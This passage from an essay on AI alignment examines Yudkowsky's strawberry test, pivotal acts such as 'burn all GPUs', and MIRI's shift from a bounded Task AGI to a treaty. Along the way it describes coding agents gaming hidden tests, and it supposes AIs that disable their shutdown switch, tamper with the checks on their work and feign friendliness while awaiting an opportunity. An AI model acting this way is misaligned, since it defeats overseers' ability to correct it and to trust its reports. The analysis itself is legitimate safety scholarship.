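Following Barnett's idea, developers could try to fix this by having a language model judge whether the code does what the user meant. The judge would probably catch many of the agent's tricks, since the models METR questioned could identify their own methods as unacceptable. But if developers also used its verdict as the reward in training, the judge would become another User2, and the agent would learn to do whatever made it press the button. By Christiano's condition, the judge would then have to be good enough to notice every trick the agent could find, in programs that are already too long for any developer to review.

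## Two identical strawberries on a plate: what the test demands

In the strawberry test, the AI has to make the two strawberries itself, because no shop sells two whose cells match one for one. The AI in Yudkowsky's labelling problem could buy its strawberry at a supermarket.

### How the wording changed

An early version of the test appears in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, an October 2017 post on the forum LessWrong. It describes the problem of getting an AI to perform a modest action that takes extremely high intelligence, such as building two strawberries with identical cells, without anything weird or disruptive happening. The wording there is the poster's summary of Yudkowsky's view, although *Corrigibility, Self-Deletion, and Identical Strawberries* (2023) quotes it as Yudkowsky's own words.

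Yudkowsky himself gave a version of the test in February 2018, on the podcast of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, shows that Harris had asked whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics could help. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Yudkowsky answered that a robot following it strictly would never get to obeying orders, because anything it did would carry some tiny risk. He also thought that people who look for a cleverer rule are working on the wrong part of the problem. He said that almost all the difficulty lies in aligning an AI on the task of making two strawberries "identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". He then added that the AI must put them on a plate and must not destroy the universe.

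In December 2018 he posted a more specific wording on Twitter, in which the AI must place the strawberries "onto this particular plate here". Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), included the usual final condition that the AI does nothing else after placing the strawberries.

These versions set quite different limits on side effects. An AI that caused a worldwide recession while making its strawberries would meet a requirement not to destroy the universe, but it would violate a requirement to avoid disruption. "Nothing else", read literally, would forbid the AI to buy fertilizer. The sensible reading is that it may do what the job needs and nothing further that its users wouldn't want, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked of the AI that paints cars.

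The standard of reliability is much lower than the wording suggests. Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so an AI could meet the standard and still be more dangerous than any machine yet built. Soares thinks it silly to look for provable guarantees, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* also says that Yudkowsky isn't asking for certainty or for an AI with exactly human values. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* mentions a minimal definition of success, which is doing a strawberry task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but sets it aside for a more complete one.

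### What each part of the job is for

Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes a strawberry rather than something else, that shows its builders can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is either corrigible or very well aligned with people's delicate, intuitive idea of what counts as doing nothing.

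The capability clause rules out AIs that are safe only because they are weak. A robot with a shopping account could put two ordinary strawberries on a plate without taking over the world, but we would learn little about alignment from that. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky wanted a task that was very clearly physically possible but hard enough that the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology.

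That also explains why he required the strawberries to match only down to the cells. A water molecule in a living strawberry drifts several times its own width in a billionth of a second, so two strawberries with every molecule in the same place would stop matching almost at once. If an AI failed at this, physics might have been the only obstacle. Cells in a ripe fruit keep their places for hours, and nothing in physics prevents a second fruit from having the same arrangement.

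Genetic copying would be too easy a test, because strawberry plants clone themselves through runners and the flesh of two berries from one plant already has practically the same DNA. (The seeds don't, since each contains an embryo with its own mixture of genes.) The berries still differ in how many cells they have and where those cells are. "Identical down to the cellular level" has no standard scientific meaning, but a reasonable one is that each cell in one berry has a counterpart in the other, of the same type and about the same size and shape, with corresponding neighbors.

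The two tasks are easy to confuse. *Corrigibility, Self-Deletion, and Identical Strawberries* asks ChatGPT how a superintelligent AI called Alice could do the job without disrupting society. In ChatGPT's plan, Alice reads public research, buys seeds and soil legally, grows genetically identical plants in a small greenhouse, puts two berries on a plate, and then deletes herself and recycles her hardware. The paper admits that the berries probably wouldn't match cell for cell, but treats the plan as a near-solution because ChatGPT understood so well what "disrupting society" means. ChatGPT did understand that, but its plan is harmless because it leaves out the new technology that makes the job likely to cause disruption.

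The clause about direction requires the AI to want what its users mean by "strawberry". *Identify goal concept*, an Arbital page, assumes that people understand the word well enough as long as nobody is trying to fool them. An AI looking for an easy way to succeed might fool them by making two lumps of strawberry tissue with a hundred cells each, or by tampering with the microscope they use to compare the berries.

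"Nothing else" is harder to satisfy than it was for the broom, because the AI must do a great deal before it can stop. It needs laboratories, experiments and energy. By the end it will also have a method for building living tissue to order, which other people could use to make much more harmful things. Leaving the equipment intact may be a worse side effect than anything that happened during the work, but destroying it might go against the users' wishes. The author who consulted ChatGPT avoided this dilemma by telling Alice to delete herself and everything she had made except the strawberries.

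Yudkowsky deliberately chose a task that raises no moral dilemma, so if an AI turned the Earth into a strawberry laboratory, moral disagreement wouldn't explain the failure. He once compared the problem to building bridges, where the ethical requirement is that the bridge not fall down and kill people, and the hard part is knowing how to meet it. He expected most discussion of AI ethics to do net harm by distracting people from technical problems.

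*Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* connects this with Yudkowsky's minimality principle, under which the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will prevent later ones from destroying the world. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. For instance, searching for strategies across every field of knowledge is dangerous, so it should happen rarely and where programmers can see it. Moral reasoning is another kind of thinking to avoid. The AI mustn't do anything terrible while building its strawberries, but if its developers need a full theory of ethics to make it safe, they have designed it badly and should start again.

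### How big the job is

A rough calculation shows which parts of the physical work are hard. A fairly large berry of 20 grams has a volume of about 20 cubic centimetres. If its cells were cubes a tenth of a millimetre across, each would take up a millionth of a cubic centimetre, so the berry would have about 20 million. With cells half as wide, it would have 160 million.

Recording a cell's position, type, and rough size and shape takes little memory, about 200 bits. Placing the cell within a hundredth of a millimetre, in a space 4 centimetres wide, takes about 12 bits for each of three directions. Distinguishing 32 types of cell takes another 5 bits, and roughly describing size and shape takes about 160. The classroom guide *Berry Full of DNA* explains that shop strawberries have eight sets of chromosomes, whereas wild ones have two. Those eight sets contain about 1.6 billion letters of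 DNA and around 100,000 genes.

| What the AI must do | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record the arrangement of cells | 20 million cells, 200 bits each | 500 megabytes |
| Record the DNA | 1.6 billion letters, 2 bits each | 400 megabytes |
| Record how active each gene is in each cell | 100,000 genes, 1 byte each | 2 terabytes |
| Place the cells of both berries | 1,000 cells a second | 11 hours |
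| Place the cells of both berries | 1 cell a second | 15 months |

Even the largest of these records would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Placing the cells is much harder. Existing bioprinters usually lay down droplets or strands of gel that each contain many living cells, rather than positioning each cell individually. A printer would also have to recreate the bonds between plant cells' walls and the fine channels that join the cells. It would have to work fast too, or the first cells would change before it placed the last ones.

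The AI could grow the berries instead. If each berry grew from a single cell, it would take about 24 rounds of doubling, or 20 million divisions. If one division in a million went differently in the second berry, there would be about 20 mismatches. Most would affect few cells, but a mistake in the tenth round could affect about 20,000, or a thousandth of the fruit. Identical seeds in identical pots would not be enough. The AI would have to watch the cells as they divided and correct them, perhaps with growth hormones that become active only where light hits them.

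Predicting how the cells respond would be another problem. In 2012 a team at Stanford published a computer model of an entire bacterium, but that bacterium had 525 genes, and a cultivated strawberry has about 200 times as many. AI can now design proteins that work as sensors or switches inside cells, which would help, but controlling 40 million cells at once would still require tools that nobody has built.

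The wording allows some shortcuts. Although Soares speaks of duplicating a strawberry, the AI only needs to make two that match each other. It could simplify the genome and grow both under conditions chosen to make them predictable. It could also choose wild strawberries, which weigh about a gram and would have about a million cells on the same assumptions. One participant in an online discussion guessed that a thousand people could solve the problem this way in about a hundred years, mostly by working out a huge number of small practical details. Another thought it might well take nanotechnology. If the first participant is right, the test requires a huge research program more than a brilliant insight, and an AI running such a program has more opportunities to do damage.

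### An AI that takes the job too seriously

Suppose the AI really does want two identical strawberries on the plate. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky listed some things it might find convenient: building superintelligences of its own, preventing anyone from shutting it down, and putting giant fortresses around the strawberries to bring the probability of success as close to 1 as possible. All are examples of instrumental convergence, and the fortresses also appear in the example of the AI that wanted its button pressed. But because this job is harder, the AI has more reason to do some of these things than the broom did.

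A broom can fill a cauldron without help, but an AI that has to develop a new branch of biotechnology would benefit from more computers and better researchers, and the best researchers it could get might be AIs more capable than itself. Its users can't forbid it to write software or build machines, because the job requires both, so they need it to recognise which machines go too far. They also need whatever it builds to stop when the job is done, and an AI that cares only about the strawberries has no reason to make it stop.

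Shutdown also matters more in a longer task. The broom needs to run for a few minutes, but a research program might last ten years. If there is a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody switches the AI off, the chance that it is still running after 120 months is 0.99^120, or about 30 per cent. Disabling the switch would more than triple its chance of finishing. The same monthly risk makes little difference to a short job, so an AI doing one has much less reason to resist shutdown.

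Once the strawberries are on the plate, the AI might still build fortresses to protect them. Someone could eat one, or the AI could have miscounted some cells. Mild optimization should make it accept these risks and stop. The problem is easy to state, but nobody has yet shown how to give an AI that disposition and keep it while the AI invents new technology.

### An AI that never wanted strawberries

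The failures above are those of an AI that has the goal its builders tried to give it. Yudkowsky called them the tip of the iceberg. His deeper worry was that nobody knows how to give a sufficiently advanced AI any chosen goal. He based this worry on human evolution.

Developers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network to lower its "loss", a score for how badly it is doing. Yudkowsky compares this to natural selection, which adjusted the genes of human ancestors. The equivalent of the loss was inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an animal passes on through its own offspring and its relatives. Selection optimized for this alone for hundreds of millions of years and eventually produced a general intelligence. But humans have hundreds of smaller goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes.

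Soares explains how this could happen. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of fitness, which they couldn't understand. Hunger and desire led to much the same behavior as a concern for fitness would have, so selection favored them. Humans later became able to understand fitness and could have calculated how much food or sex would best spread their genes. Instead they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

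The substitutes can become very different from the original. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people partly want children, but also want sex, marriage, social status, and things like pornography that work against having children, and that some devote their lives to collecting coins.

The same argument would apply to the strawberry AI. Suppose its developers train it on thousands of laboratory tasks and reward it when two tissue samples match. An AI that wants neat data, the checker's approval, or some mixture of drives with no name can earn the same reward as one that wants matching samples. These AIs might act very differently once they can build new technology and have options they never had in the laboratory. Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to such situations better than its alignment will.

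Yudkowsky's paperclip example was originally about this problem. He told Harris that in his version, an AI comes out of training with a more or less random goal, which happens to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. Nobody asks it for paperclips, whereas in the popular story a factory's owners do, and the AI turns the universe into them. An AI with a random goal might still make the strawberries. Yudkowsky expected many kinds of AI to act friendly so that people would give them resources, much as a conman lies for money without enjoying it. An AI that made two perfect strawberries could therefore still be waiting for a better opportunity.

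The comparison with evolution has weaknesses. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that building an AGI will resemble human evolution in some ways and not in others, and that any solution to alignment will have to exploit some of the differences. The human example alone doesn't show which proposals do this successfully. The same commenter wondered whether raising a child might also count as developing an intelligence. Another noted that evolution selected behavior directly, whereas some AI designs learn a model of the world and a goal separately, then use the model to plan. This commenter expected the goal in such a design to carry over to new situations somewhat better, but not nearly well enough to solve the problem.

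Developers also have advantages that evolution lacked. Natural selection couldn't foresee condoms or intervene when people invented them. Developers can examine a network's behavior in as many situations as they can invent, adjust it directly and look for signs of goals they don't want. Breeders who chose dogs for friendliness got friendly dogs, though those dogs never became smarter than the breeders. Soares accepts that people who can foresee these difficulties have a better chance than natural selection did, but he doesn't find the current proposals promising.

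The evolution of humans is a single case, but that is enough to show that training for a goal need not produce a mind with that goal. It is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's broader claim that the same would be true of any method of producing general intelligence that resembles the current ones. The coding agents that METR caught cheating are more relevant, since developers had trained them by methods in actual use. They are evidence that substitutes for the intended goal appear in real AI training, but developers were able to notice the cheating, and Yudkowsky fears they won't be able to with a more capable AI.

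### "90% of the work, if not 99%"

After giving the evolutionary argument, Yudkowsky estimated how much of the work of alignment the strawberry test covers. According to MIRI's transcript, he said that even if people want only two identical strawberries on a plate and a universe that is still there, achieving that is already "90% of the work, if not 99%". This doesn't include inventing the biotechnology, which is left to the AI. The remaining 1 to 10 per cent is whatever else it would take to align an AI with more ambitious aims. If research on the strawberry problem took 20 years, the rest would take another 2.2 years at 90 per cent, or about ten weeks at 99.

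Nobody has made a list of the work to check this against. It was a remark in a conversation, best read as a claim about where the difficulty lies. Yudkowsky thought that every target requires overcoming the same obstacle, getting an advanced AI to have any particular goal and keep it, and that this obstacle is much larger than the differences between the targets. In 2015 he had leaned towards thinking that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a cautious genie, but by 2018 he seems to have mostly changed his mind.

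If human values add so little work, it is puzzling that MIRI still wanted to start with a limited job. Soares agrees that working out how to aim an AGI at all is harder than working out where to aim it, yet he considers coherent extrapolated volition "prohibitively difficult" as a goal for the first one. Yudkowsky's view of timing suggests a reason. He told Harris that alignment was probably not impossible, and that a textbook from 60 years in the future might even make it look fairly simple. But he feared that a careless team could finish two years before a careful one and destroy the world in the meantime. The extra 2.2 years implied by the 90 per cent figure could therefore be fatal. If the true figure is 99 per cent, the extra ten weeks would be much easier to make up, and the case for a limited first job is a good deal weaker.

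### Diamonds and human values

Other targets help separate the parts of the problem. Arbital's diamond maximizer is an imaginary AI that makes as much diamond as it can, and the challenge is to write a program for one, assuming an arbitrarily large computer. Diamond has an unusually clear physical definition, as a material in which each carbon atom is bonded to four others, so the builders don't have to describe anything as complicated as human happiness.

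It is still very hard. A reward based on the AI's sensors can go wrong in the same way as User2's button. If the program refers to carbon atoms directly, it has to find them in the AI's own model of the world, and that model may change. An AI that starts out thinking in terms of atoms may later think in terms of nuclei and electrons, or of something physicists haven't discovered, and it must still identify which parts of the new model are carbon. Arbital calls this the ontology identification problem.

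| Target | How much the AI should produce | Does it have to stop? | What it must know about human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond maximizer | As much as possible | No | Nothing |
| Two identical strawberries | Two | Yes | Enough to avoid disruption |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whatever people would want | Only if people would want it to | Everything, or how to find it out |

A working diamond maximizer would turn the Earth and everyone on it into diamond, so nobody proposes to build one. Building one on purpose would show that people can direct an AI, which is only one of the three things Soares finds in the strawberry test. The test also requires restraint, and an AI that pursued extrapolated volition would have to capture all the detail of what people care about.

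Yudkowsky's figure of 90 per cent depends on how much of the work the three targets share. If people can't reliably give an advanced AI any goal, they can't build even the diamond maximizer, and the three targets are nearly equally hard to reach. If giving an AI a goal is fairly easy, the remaining work is mostly restraint and the content of human values, where the targets differ most. The strawberry task could then take much less than 90 per cent of the work, or even be harder than some more ambitious target. The commenter who contrasted evolution with AI planning thought something like this, and expected that an AI could learn its user's preferences more easily than it could combine a narrow task with corrigibility.

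The strawberry test is about what Yudkowsky, in MIRI's transcript, calls narrow alignment, as opposed to the ambitious kind that aims at a happy intergalactic civilization. People now use the test's name for the narrow kind. In *Types and Degrees of Alignment* (2023), Mowshowitz describes "strawberry alignment" as a well-constrained version of following instructions to the letter. He distinguishes it from "friendly" alignment, in which an AI cares about people enough to spend resources on keeping them alive. An AI with strawberry alignment might not care about people at all, so any good it did would depend on someone finding a useful instruction to give it. Mowshowitz thought it unclear how hard that would be, especially on the first try.

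## Destroying all GPUs: the kind of job the AGI was for

Two identical strawberries would be of little use to anyone. The job MIRI actually had in mind for a Task AGI was to stop other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. MIRI (2017) explained where this job fitted into its view of the future in a fundraising appeal. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely have led to it, and then asked the same question about each answer:

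a good long-run future ← a stable period for careful decisions ← an end to the acute risk from AGI ← a technology that ends it ← a task-directed AGI that develops the technology ← a minimal aligned AGI ← a careful project that leads its rivals and understands its own system ← early AGI designs that people can understand and align

MIRI did not want the first AGI to create a good future directly, because people know very little about what the best long-run future would be. Deciding in a hurry would probably lead to disastrous mistakes. Humanity would need a stable period to improve its judgment and learn how to align a fully autonomous AGI. That stability was impossible while several groups were close to building something lethal, so the acute risk had to end first.

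Ending the acute risk would take some new technology. MIRI thought several might work but expected people to build AGI before any of them. The best hope was therefore for a Task AGI to develop the technology by doing a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs. MIRI called this system a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with only the capability it needs to end the risk.

The project that built such an AGI would need tight security, plenty of resources, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. It would also need to keep its research private and be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a long time on safety. Its developers would have to know what problem each part of the AGI was working on, and change the system only in ways that preserved this understanding. MIRI thought most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years,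 so developers had to choose an understandable design early. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

### Two misreadings

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger explains that developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" should make the system as safe as they can and give it as few abilities as they can, since each extra ability adds difficulty and another way to fail. He was correcting readers who took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned AGI", as if MIRI were recommending the least alignment work developers could get away with. A good design should still work, or fail safely, if the AGI turns out much smarter than intended.

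Other readers thought the chain was MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. The mistake was understandable, because MIRI had once planned to build one, and its 2013 mission statement still allowed for it "as necessary". But by 2017 it was working only on the last link, the search for designs that people could understand and align. Bensinger described the chain as what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, which is compatible with great pessimism. With invented figures, if a good future had a 10 per cent chance and 60 per cent of good futures came about this way, the chain would have a 6 per cent chance of happening.

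One commenter doubted that "minimal" was a meaningful target. A minimal calculator is hard to imagine, the commenter argued, because building a useful one requires understanding arithmetic, and that understanding is enough to build a perfect one. If intelligence also depends on one simple algorithm, the first AGI might start out near the limit of what is possible. So far, AI hasn't developed that way. Language models have become more capable in steps as developers made them larger and trained them longer, so developers have some choice about how capable a system to build.

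### Why not build the sovereign first?

Issa Rice, who has compiled timelines of MIRI's history, asked in the same discussion why three was the right number of stages for the plan. MIRI seemed to have gone from one stage (build a sovereign) to two (build a Task AGI, then a sovereign) and then to three (build a minimal aligned AGI, then a Task AGI, then a sovereign). Rice added that MIRI had not explained even the first change, a point that Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's plans, had already made.

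The third step was probably a misunderstanding. "Task-directed" describes what an AGI does and "minimal" describes how capable it is, so one system can be both. A MIRI staff member later summarized the middle of the chain as using a limited Task AGI to keep humanity from killing itself with AGI, and included no separate minimal system before it.

The same person's main reason for the first change was that it didn't seem realistic to get coherent extrapolated volition working before a rival destroyed the world. A Task AGI might still turn out to be harder to align than a sovereign that pursued extrapolated volition. But a sovereign that was only 95 per cent right might also cause suffering on an enormous scale, which was much less likely with a limited AI that did not model people.

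### Burning all GPUs

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". A pivotal act is a single large action that would end the danger from other AGIs. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most AI.

Yudkowsky did not advocate destroying all GPUs. The AGI would have to build nanomachines and send them into a very complicated world to hunt down every GPU, which would make the job needlessly hard to align. He said every pivotal act he knew of was far outside what people consider acceptable to propose, so he picked one he could truthfully deny wanting. He called it a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would require. He noted that if it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny wanting it.

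Yudkowsky used the example to test alignment proposals by asking how each would help align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He thought many clever-sounding ideas fail immediately, because the AI they describe either couldn't do anything so powerful or would be no easier to align if it could. The test relies on the example being only a "mild" overestimate of the power needed for the act he would really choose. Nobody can check this without knowing what that act is, and if it needs far less power, the test rejects proposals that would have been good enough.

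The job is a little like painting every car pink, since the AI has to find every object of one kind on Earth and do something to it without hurting anyone. But governments and companies would resist losing their GPUs much more than most people would resist a change in the color of their cars. Factories would also keep making new GPUs. A bounded job could begin a long stable period, but to make it last, either the AI would have to keep destroying chips, so the job would no longer be bounded, or people would have to use the interval to set up some other form of control. Yudkowsky wrote of preventing a disaster "in six months or three years", while the 2017 chain called for a period long enough to solve alignment completely.

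### Could a weaker AI do it?

If an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act, developers could avoid most of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky argued that no such act exists. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Within about two years of one group being able to destroy the world with an AGI, five others will be able to as well.
- People cannot stop them with the abilities they have now.
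- An AI that could stop them must therefore be able to do things that people can't work out how to do themselves.
- An AI that can do such things is dangerous unless its builders have managed to align it.

He compared a weak AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. He said an AI capable of a pivotal act was more like a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents that.

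His claim about rivals relied on GPUs being everywhere and algorithms constantly improving. However, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from ASML. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous AI would need, so controlling hardware alone would only delay the rivals.

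People may also be able to stop AGI without an AI's help. They hadn't done so by 2022, but few governments had seriously considered it. They may have lacked the will more than the ability, and an alarming accident could change that.

An AI might also help people do things they could already do in principle, but faster or more convincingly, such as demonstrating the danger or finding better ways to verify what a data center is doing. Yudkowsky was dismissive of such ideas. He said that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from destroying the world. He is surely right about that example, but it is one of the weaker ones.

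His last claim is not true of every AI that surpasses people. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but it is not going to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that can invent nanotechnology to destroy GPUs could use the same skills for something else, which is also why he doubted that an AGI could be limited by subject.

Training makes this harder. Developers can let an AI fail millions of times at a cheap, safe task, but they can't do that with nanotechnology. The AI also wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs because, as Yudkowsky observed, people would notice. Both its abilities and its alignment would have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous situation it had never encountered.

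Paul Christiano disputed this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He expected early powerful AIs to do large projects by combining many smaller tasks they had practised, at first with a lot of human involvement. He also argued that people could check the results, which is much easier than producing them in nearly every field of research. This account is plausible, but checking may be the weak point, since coding agents already write programs that pass every visible test and fail the hidden ones.

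Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had named a weak pivotal act. This is some evidence that none exists, since anyone who had thought of one would presumably have announced it. But few people were looking, and they were looking for a single act, when several weaker measures combined might have the same effect.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI becomes capable enough to end the danger before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Gradual progress doesn't determine which comes first. One participant in the debate pointed out that if the dangerous level comes first, gradual progress may be worse, because the world then spends longer between the two levels.

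Events since then have given some support to each side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a look back at the year since their book, describes agents that can automate software tasks lasting hours. As Christiano predicted, AI has become very useful before becoming catastrophically dangerous. But the review also describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model with the hacking ability of a nation state, which its developers had "stumbled upon". It is hard to be confident that useful abilities will stay ahead of dangerous ones when both appear in the same models.

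### A very low bar

*AGI Ruin* also contains Yudkowsky's clearest statement of the minimum. He asks for an AGI that can carry out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, the same limit as in the strawberry test. Read literally, this standard would allow an AGI with a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone. He also put it more starkly, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

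He did not consider 49 per cent a good result. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in making death less than certain, and that a project able to do this could probably get the risk below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. If so, it hardly matters which figure one uses. But he gave no argument for this view in the statement itself, and a project could conceivably get the risk down to 40 per cent and be unable to reduce it further.

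To meet the minimum, an AGI must both carry out a pivotal task and limit the chance of killing a billion people. A sponge has almost no chance of killing that many people, but it can't carry out a pivotal task.

Yudkowsky was describing how hard alignment is, not telling developers when to switch on their AGI. But a project with such an AGI would have to decide. Let p be the probability that running it kills everyone, and q the probability that somebody else's AGI will do so if the project holds back. If nothing else matters, the project should run its AGI when

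p < q

Yudkowsky thought q was close to 1, in which case an AGI with p = 0.4 would more than halve the danger. Someone who put q at 0.2 would think the same AGI doubled it. MIRI wanted the project to have a large lead so that it could wait and try to reduce p. A 50 per cent standard sounds reckless to people who think, as Christiano did, that humanity has other ways to survive.

### Objections to a single decisive act

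Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could make the world safer in many smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research and giving convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also use up what he called "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If he is right, the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous rises as the rest of the world becomes better defended.

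He also objected to the amount of power involved. An AI lab that could destroy every GPU on Earth could force governments to do almost anything, yet Yudkowsky imagined it using this power only to restrict access to computers. Governments would correctly see the lab as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret. He called this kind of plan "toxic".

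I find this objection strong, partly because solving alignment would not answer it. The 2017 chain called for a project that had trustworthy leaders and kept its research secret. According to Bensinger, "trustworthy" meant, among other things, that everyone in command understood the danger and that non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. Those requirements are sensible, but a foreign government could not check whether a secret project met them, and it would have good reason to assume the worst.

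Christiano preferred ordinary political influence. He agreed that restricting powerful AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival. Another critic doubted that successful futures usually contain a pivotal event, because the forces that keep AI under control might gradually grow strong enough without anyone recognising a turning point at the time.

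These objections don't solve Yudkowsky's underlying problem, which is that something has to stop the least careful developer, however many careful ones there are. Christiano did not claim otherwise, and he agreed that AIs could disempower humanity in an abrupt coup. He also accepted that having AIs do alignment research doesn't guarantee that alignment gets solved, since they might fail at it too. He argued that safety could come from an accumulation of measures, but this would require those measures to keep pace with the most dangerous AI in the world.

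### How the plan ended

MIRI was supposed to contribute at the far end of the chain. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares announced that this work had "largely failed". In the research he had been most excited about, the team had hoped to find a practical foundation for AI other than gradient descent that would make AI easier to align. He was not sure whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Progress was also too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive.

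Some of the staff left and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI was just as pessimistic about most other people's proposals, so it had no obvious alternative. Another ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, according to an employee who still thought it was the right bet.

This failure is only weak evidence that nobody can build an AGI whose workings people understand. Christiano similarly argued that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence about whether corrigibility is workable. MIRI was a small nonprofit that had spent about three years on the new research, and established fields routinely solve problems that it could not. But the chain had a deadline, and the leading developers went on using gradient descent.

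On April Fool's Day in 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as only ostensibly a joke. In it, Yudkowsky declared that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. About two months later, he published *AGI Ruin*, which contains his example of burning all GPUs. By then, MIRI had already given up on the main research meant to help somebody build an AGI capable of that.

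In 2023 MIRI made it its first priority to get governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its second to explain the danger to the public. Alignment research came third, because it was unlikely to succeed in time unless a halt gave researchers longer to work. In a 2024 statement on communications, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. By the end of 2025, it had about seven people working on communications and a separate team on governance, and supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

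### A treaty instead of a machine

The governance team has written the kind of agreement it thinks is needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

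The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ operations in total | Banned |

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of that. Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring and about five years to reach the total ban. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rules fairly quickly but would struggle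 to train anything very large.

Better algorithms could make these limits too loose, so the agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. The draft agreement is an attempt at such a halt, and would use inspections to achieve much of what the nanomachines were supposed to achieve by destroying GPUs.

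If sanctions and other measures failed, MIRI's draft would still allow countries to carry out targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Governments would hold this power, rather than a company with an AGI, and the countries running the agreement would review its use. That answers part of Christiano's objection. MIRI has in effect taken up the political route he thought more promising in 2022, though mainly because it lost hope in the technical one.

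MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft all at once. It imagines that the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then share information about their systems and test ways to verify limits on training. In autumn 2026, after AI company leaders and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown, MIRI published a policy statement endorsed by Soares and Yudkowsky. It began an advertising campaign that November. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement never explained what superintelligence was or why it might kill anyone.

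### What is left of the bounded AGI

The beginning of the 2017 chain is almost unchanged. MIRI still wants to end the acute risk before anyone makes irreversible decisions about the long-run future, but it now hopes the agreement, rather than a Task AGI, will provide "breathing room" for research on how to design superhuman minds safely.

The agreement would still permit narrow AI systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and its technical body could authorise special training runs for medicine or safety. But these systems would be safe mainly because they could do little else. Developers can build a program that reads X-rays, for example, without solving mild optimization or corrigibility. A Task AGI, by contrast, was supposed to be capable of enormous harm and refrain from it.

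MIRI's leaders would also like people to use the time to make themselves smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to these more capable successors. In 2024, MIRI presented this as the alternative to attempting alignment at humanity's present ability. Making people smarter thus replaces the Task AGI as the step between the present danger and a more ambitious AI.

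If the agreement held for decades, researchers would have much less reason to start with a bounded AGI. They might still give their first system a small job as a precaution, but they would no longer need it to perform a pivotal act, and they would have time to work on a sovereign's goals. If the agreement failed, the old deadline would return, and the world would again need something like the Task AGI, which MIRI no longer expects anyone to align in time.

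## Whether the strawberry test measures the minimum

People use the strawberry test to support three different claims:

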